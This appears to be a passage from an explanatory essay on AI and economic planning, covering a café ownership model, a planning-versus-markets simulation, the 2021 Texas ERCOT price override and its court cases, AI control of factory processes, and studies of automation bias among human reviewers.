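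If she owns her café, joining headquarters brings her one-sixth of £6, or £1. The three orders in which she is on her own bring half of α × £6, which is 60p when α is 0.2. Her reward for the hour is therefore £1.60. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns nothing on her own, because she has no café. But when she joins headquarters, both cafés come into play, and she receives one-sixth of λ × £6, or λ pounds. Central ownership gives her more reason to work hard if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is:

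λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Each party does too little because it keeps only part of what its effort adds, so stronger incentives raise the total. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. At λ = 1.5, the managers would work a little less under central ownership, but extra effort at headquarters might make up the difference.

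The result reverses if each café is useless without what its manager knows and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café no longer helps, because the person who understands it is missing. The manager's reward no longer includes the multiplier, so it falls to £1 under central ownership and stays at £1.60 if she owns the café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership produces more, however useful coordination would have been. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thus reach Hayek's conclusion for a different reason. Hayek thought the person on the spot would decide better, while the manager in their model learns more about her customers because she owns the business.

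AI changes this if it can use sales data, transcripts and the way experts work to extract what the manager knows. Headquarters can then own that knowledge as well as the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI can also increase the number of shops that headquarters can follow at once. If it can process only K of N shops, and the managers are all alike, the sufficient condition becomes:

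λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In the forty-shop bakery chain, with α again at 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.8 if head office can follow only ten shops, while 1.2 is enough if it can follow all forty.

Retailers began moving decisions from shop managers to software long before current AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software that told each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", said its co-founder Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and later generated their restocking orders automatically. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The two companies are good evidence that software can take decisions away from shop managers. The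 sales figures are weaker evidence, because a retailer can grow for many reasons and still let its managers decide. Walmart is also a poor model for a national planner, because it buys from suppliers at prices it did not have to work out for itself.

### Knowledge that flows outwards, or does not yet exist

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are wrong about who holds the tacit knowledge. In a franchise, the company's manual already covers much of the local manager's work. Headquarters staff often have the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and running a supply chain. If AI makes those skills available to anyone, a café owner can forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, and points to online platforms where millions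 of small sellers share logistics and payment systems but run their own businesses.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also move decisions away from the centre, but expect central control to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on each other. They expect it to do worse in some cases, such as rare situations with little data and decisions that cannot wait for a signal to reach a distant computer. The disagreement is about the size of λ and α and about whose knowledge AI copies first. Neither paper measures these for any actual firm, and the answer probably differs between a café and a power grid. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. This doubt is fair because the café managers can work elsewhere and their customers can eat elsewhere, while a national planner might leave both groups without alternatives.

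Economists of the Austrian school, to which Mises and Hayek belonged, make the more basic objection that much of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people trade, whereas Goldfarb asks where existing knowledge will go. Kiesling distinguishes computation, which processes data, from economic calculation, in which people judge what they would give up for something. A price records many such judgements. If trading stops, a planner has only old prices to process. Martinelli adds that entrepreneurs set new goals, whereas an AI system pursues goals that somebody gave it, and concludes that no advance in AI could make central planning possible.

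Martinelli's conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. A person can give an AI agent a goal as broad as finding a product that people will pay for, and the agent can then set itself many smaller goals that nobody specified. Kiesling's point about trade is harder to answer, because a new product's success depends on whether people who are free to keep their money choose to buy it. Parson grants Max unlimited computing power but still lets people choose what they consume, partly because Max may have no other way to learn what they want. He also concludes that Max might do better to use market prices than to calculate them all from scratch. This supports the Austrians' view that markets are needed, but a planner could still change the prices afterwards.

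### A planner against two markets

Fernández Salguero tested planning against markets in a simulation in June 2026. The simulated economies had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and faced problems such as corruption, cyberattacks and bad data. The planner observed demand with an average error of about 3 per cent and used an input-output table to calculate how much each sector should produce. In the ordinary market, firms responded to profits, and prices adjusted to shortages over ten rounds. A second design, the "meta-market", had smoother prices and larger reserves.

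A separate part of the program scored each outcome on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, so lower scores are better. It combined the scores using 25 sets of weights, to allow for disagreement about what matters.

| System | Mean loss, first ten economies | Mean loss, five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 |
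| Ordinary market | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and under every set of weights. A search found no combination of problems that would make it lose, and the planner won again in 100 more economies.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless says that the results do not show that planning is better. The program assigned the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, so some sectors were bound to have no firm. In the economy he checked, 61 sectors (40.7 per cent) had none. No firm could move into an empty sector, however high its price rose, but the planner set an output for every sector. The 100 extra economies could not correct this flaw, because the same program generated them.

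The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so a planner that spied on households or forced people to work would have scored just as well. The program deliberately raised the weight on rights, which could lower only the markets' scores.

The planner was also the only one to use the table of what each industry needs from the others. Firms in the markets did not have to buy those inputs, which may have made production too easy for them, but they also could not coordinate around a bottleneck. The planner had a rule to meet at least 94 per cent of demand for essential goods where capacity allowed, while the markets had no rationing or public reserves. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left an average of 8 per cent of demand for essential goods unmet, compared with 78 per cent in the ordinary market. Fernández Salguero attributes this difference to the priority rule,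 but a government could apply such a rule to a market too.

He also tested whether exaggerating one's needs brought any advantage. It did not, because an audit caught and penalised 91 per cent of the false reports. But in the simulation the auditor had a separate estimate of each true need, a check that Gosplan did not have on its factory directors.

A fairer comparison would require both systems to obtain the same inputs, let firms enter empty sectors, and calculate rights violations from what each system did. The simulation instead mostly tests computation, an obstacle to planning that computers had already removed.

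### Who sets the goal, and who could remove the planner?

Parson prefers a version of Max that, unlike Gosplan, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price. Max then adds a tax or subsidy to cover the harm or benefit to everyone else. Economists call these Pigovian taxes, after Arthur Pigou. If a factory's paint costs £20 and making it does £5 of damage to a river, the buyer pays £25. Managers keep their profits, so they have a reason to cut costs, which solves much of Quantity Max's incentive problem.

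Max still needs an objective function. Parson suggests that four numbers might come close to defining it: how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to value material consumption against things like a clean environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could fix them in law and revise them periodically. Four numbers are few enough for the public to debate, and they give lobbyists fewer provisions to target than a tax code full of exemptions.

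Lobbyists could then target the steps between the four numbers and the price of paint. Someone has to estimate the damage to the river, and an engineer who understates it could save the factory a lot of money. Parson considers this kind of capture the biggest risk in setting Max's goal, because a small influence over Max would bring unprecedented power and the result would look neutral. Max could also adjust prices for each person. Parson starts with a tax on firms that make their workers miserable, then asks what would stop a government from charging people more for being grumpy or holding unpopular religious beliefs.

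He proposes that people harmed by Max's decisions should be able to get an explanation, an independent review and, where justified, compensation. This would meet Bovens's definition of accountability if the reviewer could impose consequences on the people who run Max. But a right to have individual decisions reviewed is not a power to remove the planner, and some versions of Max would be much harder to remove than others. A legislature could set all the Pigovian adjustments to zero, and people would go on trading at the prices they had agreed. If it switched off Quantity Max, factories would have no prices and no practice in finding suppliers, so the legislature might not dare to do it.

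Samothrakis focuses more on the people who would run the planning system. He proposes choosing many members of a planning institution by lot and giving nobody a permanent job there. Secondments would last five to seven years. This would make it harder to build a career on controlling the plan, but it could also leave short-term members dependent on the engineers who maintain the software.

Pałka describes a future in which nobody appoints the planner. An algorithm chooses the tune a person wakes to, the breakfast she eats, the work she does and the date she spends the evening with. She rates everything, and the next day is better. The system sometimes offers her a choice, but her own choices turn out worse, and she eventually stops making them. Her ratings can change what the algorithm chooses for her, but they do not oblige anyone to explain who designed the system or what it is for.

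Pałka argues that people have been able to defend markets as both efficient and free, and would have to choose between efficiency and freedom if planning became more efficient. He does not claim to have proved that it will. He fears that people would never consciously make that choice, and compares the situation to New Haven, Connecticut, which a century ago had one of the largest concentrations of eighteenth-century houses in the United States and now has three. Nobody decided to demolish them all, but no single house seemed worth keeping. People could hand over control of their diet, entertainment and work in the same way, with good reasons each time.

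Pałka thinks it hardly matters to the person living this life whether a government or a group of companies does the planning. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to end the planning, because voters can replace a government if elections still work, while a customer can only leave a company, and only if there is another one to go to. Pałka suggests competition law and limits on collecting personal data as ways to slow the change, though he accepts that some of these measures might only delay it.

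## The Texas electricity market in February 2021

In electricity, software already does much of what Lange wanted from a planning board. Across most of Texas, a program decides every five minutes how much each power plant should produce and calculates a price for each part of the grid. Companies own the plants and state the prices at which they will run them, so the program does not have to estimate their costs. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit corporation that utilities formed in 1970, runs the grid and the program under the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission. During a deadly winter storm in February 2021, the commission decided that the program's prices were wrong and told ERCOT to override them.

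### How the program chooses power plants

The method is called security-constrained economic dispatch. ERCOT's training slides, *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), list its inputs. Each company submits a curve showing the price it wants for each level of output, and reports every few seconds what its plant can currently do. The program then finds the cheapest way to meet demand at those offer prices. It must stay within each plant's minimum and maximum output, the amount the plant can change its output in five minutes, and the amount of power each line can carry. "Security-constrained" means the lines must also not be overloaded if another line or a plant suddenly fails.

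This is a linear programme like Kantorovich's, and its prices are shadow prices. The price at any place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there. A megawatt-hour is roughly the electricity an American home uses in a month.

Suppose a remote plant offers 100 megawatts (MW) at $20 per MWh, a city plant offers 100 MW at $60, and the city needs 150 MW. The table shows the results for one hour with no limit on the line between the two plants, and with a limit of 70 MW.

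| | No line limit | 70 MW limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote plant's output | 100 MW | 70 MW |
| City plant's output | 50 MW | 80 MW |
| Total cost at offer prices | $5,000 | $6,200 |
| Price at the remote plant | $60 | $20 |
| Price in the city | $60 | $60 |
| Line's shadow price | $0 | $40 |

With no limit on the line, the remote plant runs at full capacity, so any extra power must come from the city plant and the price is $60 in both places. With the limit, the remote plant has 30 MW to spare that cannot reach the city, so an extra megawatt-hour costs $20 at the remote end and $60 in the city. One more megawatt of line capacity would replace $60 power with $20 power, so the line's shadow price is $40.

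The limit also gives the city plant's owner some power over the price, because the city cannot do without the plant. ERCOT's program therefore runs twice. The first run leaves out bottlenecks that too few companies compete to relieve, and the second caps the offers of plants that could exploit those bottlenecks.

The program produces a new result every five minutes, so nobody approves each one. It sends every plant an instruction, and a company may have to pay a charge if its plant strays too far from that instruction. Owners still choose their offers, but the program then determines which plants produce.

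### Pricing a shortage

Now suppose the city plant partly freezes and can produce only 40 MW. With 70 MW from the remote plant, the city gets 110 of the 150 MW it needs. Nobody has more power to sell there, so no company's offer can set the price, and somebody has to choose it.

The "value of lost load" is the hypothetical price a customer would pay to avoid losing power. In February 2021 the Public Utility Commission of Texas's rules set it at $9,000 per MWh, the same as the price ceiling. Chief Justice Hecht (2024), in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC*, explains that Texas pays generators only for the energy they produce, not for standing ready. Owners of plants that seldom run therefore depend on a few hours of very high prices. A formula on ERCOT's computers was supposed to raise the price towards $9,000 as reserves ran low.

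Such a formula can fail during blackouts. If the operator in the example disconnects 45 MW of customers, the remaining demand is 105 MW and the city has 5 MW in reserve. A formula that counts only connected customers and spare capacity would show no shortage and could return a price near $60, even though almost a third of demand is unserved.

### The storm

ERCOT knew that severe cold was coming and warned plant owners on 8 February, but plants still failed. The federal report *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021) found that freezing caused 44 per cent of the failures across Texas and neighbouring states. Fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31 per cent. Four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures within the plants' stated limits. Federal investigators had recommended better winter protection after a similar freeze in 2011.

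ERCOT ordered the first blackouts at 1.20 a.m. on 15 February. More plants kept failing, and the grid's frequency, which drops from 60 hertz when demand exceeds supply, fell below 59.4. After nine minutes at that level, protective equipment would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of further generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators cut off more customers, which brought the frequency back up after a little over four minutes. By that evening the blackouts had reached 20,000 MW. Some cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power plants, which made the shortage worse.

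More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. The state's final count was 246 deaths, close to two-thirds of them from hypothermia, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). The state classified 148 as direct results of the storm, 92 as indirect and six as possible. In May 2021, when the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the real number was four or five times as high.

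### The order to hold prices at $9,000

On the evening of 15 February, ERCOT told the commission that prices had dropped as low as $1,200 during the blackouts. It believed the formula was treating the reserves ERCOT had to hold back as a sign that the blackouts were over. The commissioners reasoned that if customers were losing power, scarcity was at its maximum and the price should be too. They ordered ERCOT to make its prices account for the customers it had cut off.

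ERCOT's software had no setting for raising the price to its ceiling. London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) describes how ERCOT instead used a field meant for another purpose. At 10.15 p.m. staff entered 19,000 MW of extra demand there, which pushed the calculated price to the ceiling. For two days the entry roughly followed the size of the blackouts. From 8.45 p.m. on 17 February it stayed at 20,000 MW, even though ERCOT cancelled the last blackout order just before midnight. The price remained at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on 19 February.

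The study also estimated average prices without the commission's orders.

| Period | Actual price per MWh | Estimate without the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February, from 10.15 p.m. | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16 February | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17 February | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18 February | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19 February, until 9 a.m. | $8,840 | $965 |

The power company Vistra paid for this study, and its subsidiary Luminant was challenging the orders in court. But the calculation used ERCOT's published data and rules, and the pattern it found is plausible. The formula produced its highest prices when the blackouts were worst, and would have brought prices down by itself once the blackouts ended.

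Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, concluded that the override should have ended with the blackouts. It estimated the resulting overpricing at $16 billion. Correcting the error would have saved consumers much less, because many utilities owned plants or had bought power in advance at a fixed price. After allowing for companies that both bought and sold power, the monitor estimated that all its proposed corrections would change ERCOT's settlements by $5.1 billion. About $900 million of that came from a separate error, in which reserves cost more than the $9,000 value of the power they protected.

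ERCOT had some grounds for continuing, since it was still in a declared emergency and told the market so. The monitor accepted that generators could have read this as an instruction to keep running, and did not oppose covering their costs if prices came down.

On 5 March the commission declined to reprice. Watson (2021) reported that its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, said it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg". Companies had already acted on the $9,000 price, and related contracts on outside exchanges were due to settle that afternoon. D'Andrea warned that a correction meant to protect consumers could bankrupt a city or a cooperative. His worry was reasonable for the outside contracts, but less so for ERCOT's own bills. Hecht later pointed out that ERCOT's rules allowed it to reprice invoices, and that a market-wide resettlement had taken place shortly before the storm.

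### Was the override justified?

The commission had a good argument for acting while the blackouts lasted. Its published rules had led companies to expect prices near $9,000 in an extreme shortage, but the formula was producing lower ones. Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step* notes that the monitor itself approved of the original order. A high price gave factories a reason to use less power and idle power plants a reason to start if they could. It also rewarded owners who had prepared for the cold. If prices had stayed low during the blackouts, those owners would have learned that preparation did not pay.

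The claim that the price rescued the grid is much weaker. The grid came closest to collapse before 2 a.m. on 15 February, about twenty hours before the override took effect. No price could thaw a frozen plant, and households on fixed rates did not see the price. D'Andrea himself called the problem "more physical than market-based".

The commission also suspended a rule that lowered the price ceiling once a hypothetical gas plant had earned $315,000 in a year. By 4 March, the plant's earnings had passed $707,000. But the lower ceiling could be as high as fifty times the price of gas, and gas had become so expensive that the commission feared this ceiling would exceed the normal one of $9,000. Suspending the faulty rule was sensible, but it removed an automatic limit on how long buyers could face extreme prices.

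The formula gave the wrong price during the blackouts. The commission had tied its order to the blackouts, but the price set in ERCOT's software did not expire when they ended, and people left that wrong price in place.

### Bankruptcies and resignations

Griddy, an electricity retailer, charged households the wholesale price plus $9.99 a month. At $9,000 per MWh, a home that used 80 kilowatt-hours in a day owed $720 for that day. Some customers received bills for thousands of dollars. Griddy went bankrupt, and its liquidation plan waived claims for charges from 15 to 19 February, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

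Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy owing ERCOT about $1.9 billion. More than $1.1 billion of this came from the price orders, and Brazos accepted that it owed about $762 million. ERCOT's *Brazos Adversary Proceeding Settlement* (2022) describes the resulting deal, which recognised ERCOT's full claim but left other companies in the market bearing part of the loss. Companies holding 96 per cent of the debt to market participants chose to accept about 65 cents on the dollar. Brazos had to sell its power plants and stop trading in the wholesale market. At ERCOT's request, the settlement also required Brazos's general manager and two vice-presidents to leave. S&P Global (2022) reported that a judge approved the plan in November 2022.

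All three commissioners resigned after the storm, and ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive. The commissioners had decided on the override and could have changed the result, so they were not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense. But their departures did not settle whether the override had helped or who should repay the excess.

### What the courts decided

CPS Energy, the city-owned utility of San Antonio, sued ERCOT for underpaying it by at least $18 million to cover other companies' defaults. It also alleged that ERCOT had kept prices at the ceiling for too long. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ended the case without deciding either complaint. All the justices agreed that such disputes belonged before the commission. They also held, by five votes to four, that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which largely protects government bodies from lawsuits.

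ERCOT is a private corporation, but Hecht (2023), in *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, emphasised how closely the state controls it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has complete authority over its finances and operations, and can penalise it or remove it from its role. Boyd and Devine, dissenting, objected that the court had never before given sovereign immunity to a purely private body, and that no statute made ERCOT part of the government. They urged the Legislature to correct the decision.

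The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reported that the ruling would probably also free ERCOT from lawsuits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage. The majority had replied that ERCOT was accountable to the state, which was accountable to voters. In Bovens's terms, ERCOT had a forum that could question and punish it. But for the price order, that forum was the commission, which had made the decision itself and had already refused to revisit the bills.

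Luminant, which said it had lost a net $1 billion buying power at $9,000, challenged the commission's orders. An appeals court sided with it in March 2023, ruling that state law left prices to competition. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2024, holding that the law also required a reliable grid and that competitive pricing might sometimes have to yield to reliability. Hecht wrote that choosing when and how to step in was "the Commission's job, not the judiciary's". The court therefore declined to consider whether the override had been necessary, or whether the blackouts alone had saved the grid.

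The Legislature passed laws on preparing for winter weather, and in 2023 it specified how the commission may direct ERCOT. To do so, the commission now normally needs a formal rule, a contested case or a written order that a majority has approved. It may still give spoken instructions in an emergency, but it must have criteria for what counts as one.

### AI in grid control rooms

ERCOT's training slides for 2026 describe the dispatch process step by step without mentioning AI. Every five minutes the optimisation program sets output and prices, and every four seconds a second program adjusts certain plants to hold the frequency at 60 hertz. Human operators still decide when to call on some reserve plants that are switched off.

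Two other American grid operators announced uses of AI in 2025, both outside dispatch. PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, said it would work with Google and its sister company Tapestry on tools to process applications from new power plants. California's operator announced a trial of software that reads reports of equipment outages. These tools prepare information for people, whereas ERCOT's much older dispatch program acts without human approval.

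People also still set the prices that apply in a shortage. The commission has reduced the value of lost load from $9,000 to $5,000 and decided how the program should price shortages of each kind of reserve. According to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), the market monitor objected that the resulting price curves would keep the program from trading off one kind of reserve against another efficiently.

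## Factories that AI schedules and adjusts

Much like a power grid, a factory must divide limited capacity among competing demands while machines fail and orders change. ERCOT's program decides only how much each power plant produces and at what price, but factory software can decide which job runs on which machine, what settings the machine uses, when it stops for repairs and what the factory buys.

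### Decisions a factory can delegate

Suppose two orders need cutting and then painting, and the factory has one machine for each task. Order A takes one hour to cut and four to paint, while order B takes four hours to cut and one to paint. Starting with A finishes both in six hours, because B is cut while A is being painted. Starting with B takes nine hours. Two sequences are easy to compare, but ten orders can pass through a single machine in 3,628,800 sequences, so scheduling programs often return a good one without proving that it is the best. The best schedule also depends on the objective. If the lorry for order B leaves after five hours, the nine-hour schedule is better, because only that schedule finishes B in time.

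*From "Connected" to "Thinking"* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent at Fuchun, a Chinese yarn-dyeing company. The agent matches more than 30 inputs, such as the density and weight of the wound yarn, to a dye concentration, temperature and pressure. Fuchun used to depend on experienced workers, whose skill was lost when they left. Now someone who knows nothing about dyeing can ask the agent for an answer, but is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

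Departments often disagree about maintenance decisions. Automation World's *Industrial AI's Next Challenge Is Deciding Who Makes The Decision?* (2026) gives an example in which AI predicts that a critical machine will fail. Maintenance wants to stop it, production has orders to fill, spare parts are three days away and finance wants the cheapest option. Suppose that stopping now costs €8,000 and a breakdown would cost €50,000. Stopping is then cheaper on average if the chance of a breakdown exceeds 16 per cent. If finance counts a lost customer and puts the cost of a breakdown at €100,000, the threshold falls to 8 per cent. As with the bakery's limit on selling out, whoever sets those two costs largely makes the decision.

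The same software could order the spare part as soon as it predicts the failure. A purchase is harder to undo than the other decisions, because a factory can change its own schedule but needs the supplier's consent to cancel an order.

Figures on how many factories use AI don't measure how much those factories delegate to it. Over 30 per cent of manufacturers in China with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the country's industry ministry (CGTN, 2026). Adoption could mean anything from using a program that drafts reports to using one that runs a furnace. At its washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, the appliance maker Midea delegates 38 kinds of task, including scheduling and maintenance, to 14 AI agents, according to Newsgd's *Midea's AI agent factory sets new standard in manufacturing*. The plant's certificate from a world-record agency,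 which praised the project's scale, is not evidence that the agents make good decisions.

### One control loop, step by step

Suppose a tank should stay half full, and software controls the valve that drains it.

1. Sensors show that the tank is 53 per cent full and that liquid is entering faster than it leaves.
2. A model of the tank predicts a level of 57 per cent in fifteen minutes if nothing changes.
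3. The program compares several valve positions and proposes opening the valve from 40 to 52 per cent.
4. A separate set of rules lets the valve move by at most five points at a time, which cuts the proposal to 45 per cent.
5. The control system moves the valve, the sensors measure the result and the cycle starts again.
6. If a reading goes missing or the program stops responding, an ordinary controller takes over. If the level still reaches 80 per cent, an interlock, a device that forces a safe action under set conditions, shuts off the inflow whatever the program proposes.

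The loop is closed because the program responds to the results of its own actions without waiting for a person. If an operator had to type in each valve position, the same software would only be giving advice. A system can also act in some cases and advise in others. In an illustration from the World Economic Forum's *How AI agents are changing manufacturing in the Global South* (2026), an agent detects a faint mark on some containers and traces it to a rise in line speed. It holds the affected batch itself but tells the operator what to adjust.

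The interlock needs its own sensor, because a program with correct logic can still make the wrong decision if it receives a faulty reading. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an instrument showed the liquid in a distillation tower falling while it was rising far above the safe level. A separate high-level alarm also failed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

Most control loops in factories contain no AI. The usual controller, known as PID, bases its correction on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A more advanced kind uses a mathematical model to set the PID controller's targets. Both can perform poorly when the weather or the raw material changes suddenly, and an operator then has to step in.

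### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators on one column adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

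JSR and the automation company Yokogawa began a project in August 2020 to give this task to a reinforcement-learning program. Such a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. The formula for the score, called the objective function, had to balance a steady level and good quality against saving energy. The program learned on a simulator, so its early mistakes did not harm the real column.

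The companies then delegated control slowly, in stages. Engineers checked the program's behaviour against past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The program began moving the valves itself only after this review. It had to stay within fixed limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Operators could switch the program off and return to ordinary control.

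The program's first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that operators had to do little more than monitor it and that all the products met the required standard. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the program replaced about 3,360 rounds of manual work. It went back into service after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant's owner formally adopted it in March 2023. It has now run for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager says it has caused no problems.

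Yokogawa (2023) also reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under the earlier manual control of the liquid level, which is not a saving for the whole plant. The long run is good evidence that the system is stable, but all of it comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa supported Control Global's coverage. Their accounts also conflict on one point. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as proof of robustness. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown.

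The operators had the authority to stop the program, but during the 35 days several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch it off. The program was moving the valves in ways they had never considered, and operators cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar move is effective or a fault. Plant staff say they have since learned new techniques by watching it.

The plant's owner evaluated safety and Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system, so the companies had at least agreed on their responsibilities before any failure. The system has a lot of autonomy, but it controls only two valves and cannot change the plant's output target or override an interlock.

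### Erlangen and Beijing in 2026

Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia are trying to give AI a much wider role. In January 2026 Siemens announced that the two companies aimed to build the first fully AI-driven factories, starting with its electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. In October Siemens presented the first tools. When new orders arrive, an agent generates several production plans and shows the planners how each would affect measures such as cost. A digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, tests the plans before anyone uses them.

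A second tool prepares the cameras that inspect circuit boards. It uses AI to generate realistic images of good and faulty boards from the design data, so the factory can prepare inspections earlier instead of waiting for physical prototypes, as engineers used to do. However, the training images could be missing a type of defect that nobody thought to simulate.

| Reported result | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
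|---|---|---|
| 840 hours without manual takeover | One column in Yokkaichi | Field test by the companies |
| 40% less steam | Controlling the level in that column | Companies' comparison with manual control |
| Up to 85% less engineering work | Preparing new circuit boards in Erlangen | Siemens announcement |
| Up to 40% shorter time to market | The same preparation | Siemens announcement |
| Up to 20% lower costs | Production planning in Erlangen | Siemens announcement |

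An "up to" figure is the best case, and the average is unknown. Siemens also credits AI, digital twins and robots with raising the plant's productivity by 69 per cent. Machine Design's *Factory Tour* repeated that figure after a visit Siemens sponsored. But Siemens says the plant's productivity grows by 7 per cent a year, which compounds to 69 per cent in under eight years. Without a starting date and a comparable plant, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from AI.

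According to press reports, people make the final decision on the production plan. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen* describes a person settling the plan in dialogue with AI agents, and Levi (2026) is headlined *"The final decision stays with a person"*. This may change, since Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* lists digital twins that optimise "without human intervention" among the partners' aims.

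Engineers in China are discussing a different safeguard, testing the agents themselves. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on whether industrial agents can work together and how to test their reliability. At another conference in November, a spokesman for the automation supplier Kyland told Zhang that AI's uncertainty conflicts with industry's need for reliability. The conflict is real, although his company sells the kind of secure industrial systems he recommends.

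Testing each agent separately would not be enough. If a job passes through 14 agents and each is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, about 13 jobs in 100 will contain at least one mistake. Agents can also change after the test. In *The Intelligent Internet Makes Agents Both "Connected" and "Trusted"*, Cui (2026) reports that the engineer Wu Hequan said in November that agents which keep learning and call on other agents are hard to supervise, and that it is hard to determine who is responsible for what they do. A useful test would therefore cover the whole chain, include broken sensors and late deliveries, and be repeated after every significant update.

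### Do people who approve recommendations catch the errors?

Writing about factory agents in Fortune (2025), a Bosch executive said that "operators remain in control, but better informed." Experiments give reason to doubt that being better informed keeps operators in control.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the chatbot's advice.

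Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

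Reliable machines create a further difficulty, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for target objects. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A planner whose agent is nearly always right is closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

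The evidence from radiologists may not apply to production planners, who can often see the effects of a bad plan within hours. Evidence from factory workers is more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) had Siemens workers inspect images of electronic products with help from AI. Some saw only a score for each product, while others also saw a coloured map of the areas that had influenced it. The workers with the map were nearly eight percentage points more accurate. The map let them check whether those areas of the product were defective, which they could not do from the score alone.

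People need time to use information, and they are also less likely to disagree when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more incorrect suggestions. Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference. The bakery's shop manager had the same reason to agree, since she could accept an order much faster than she could dispute it.

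The reviewer also needs authority to stop the system, and the calls in Yokkaichi show that a stop button alone does not provide it. Managers have to say in advance that operators may stop it without asking, and they have to accept some unnecessary stops. If an operator loses a bonus for each hour of lost output, while the company blames the software for any fault she lets through, her safest choice is to approve everything. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a problem, and the line stops if the team cannot fix it in time. This works only because the company treats pulling the cord as part of the job.

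A factory could test whether its planners catch errors by slipping a few deliberately flawed plans into the approval queue, blocking them from reaching the machines and counting how many the planners reject. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. The statement that a person decides identifies who approves a plan, but readers can't tell how many bad plans that person would stop until Siemens or its customers publish such a rejection rate.

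### Who certifies a machine that keeps learning?

The law relies on manufacturers as well as operators to keep machines from injuring people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and sign a declaration that it meets the safety requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out this assessment itself.

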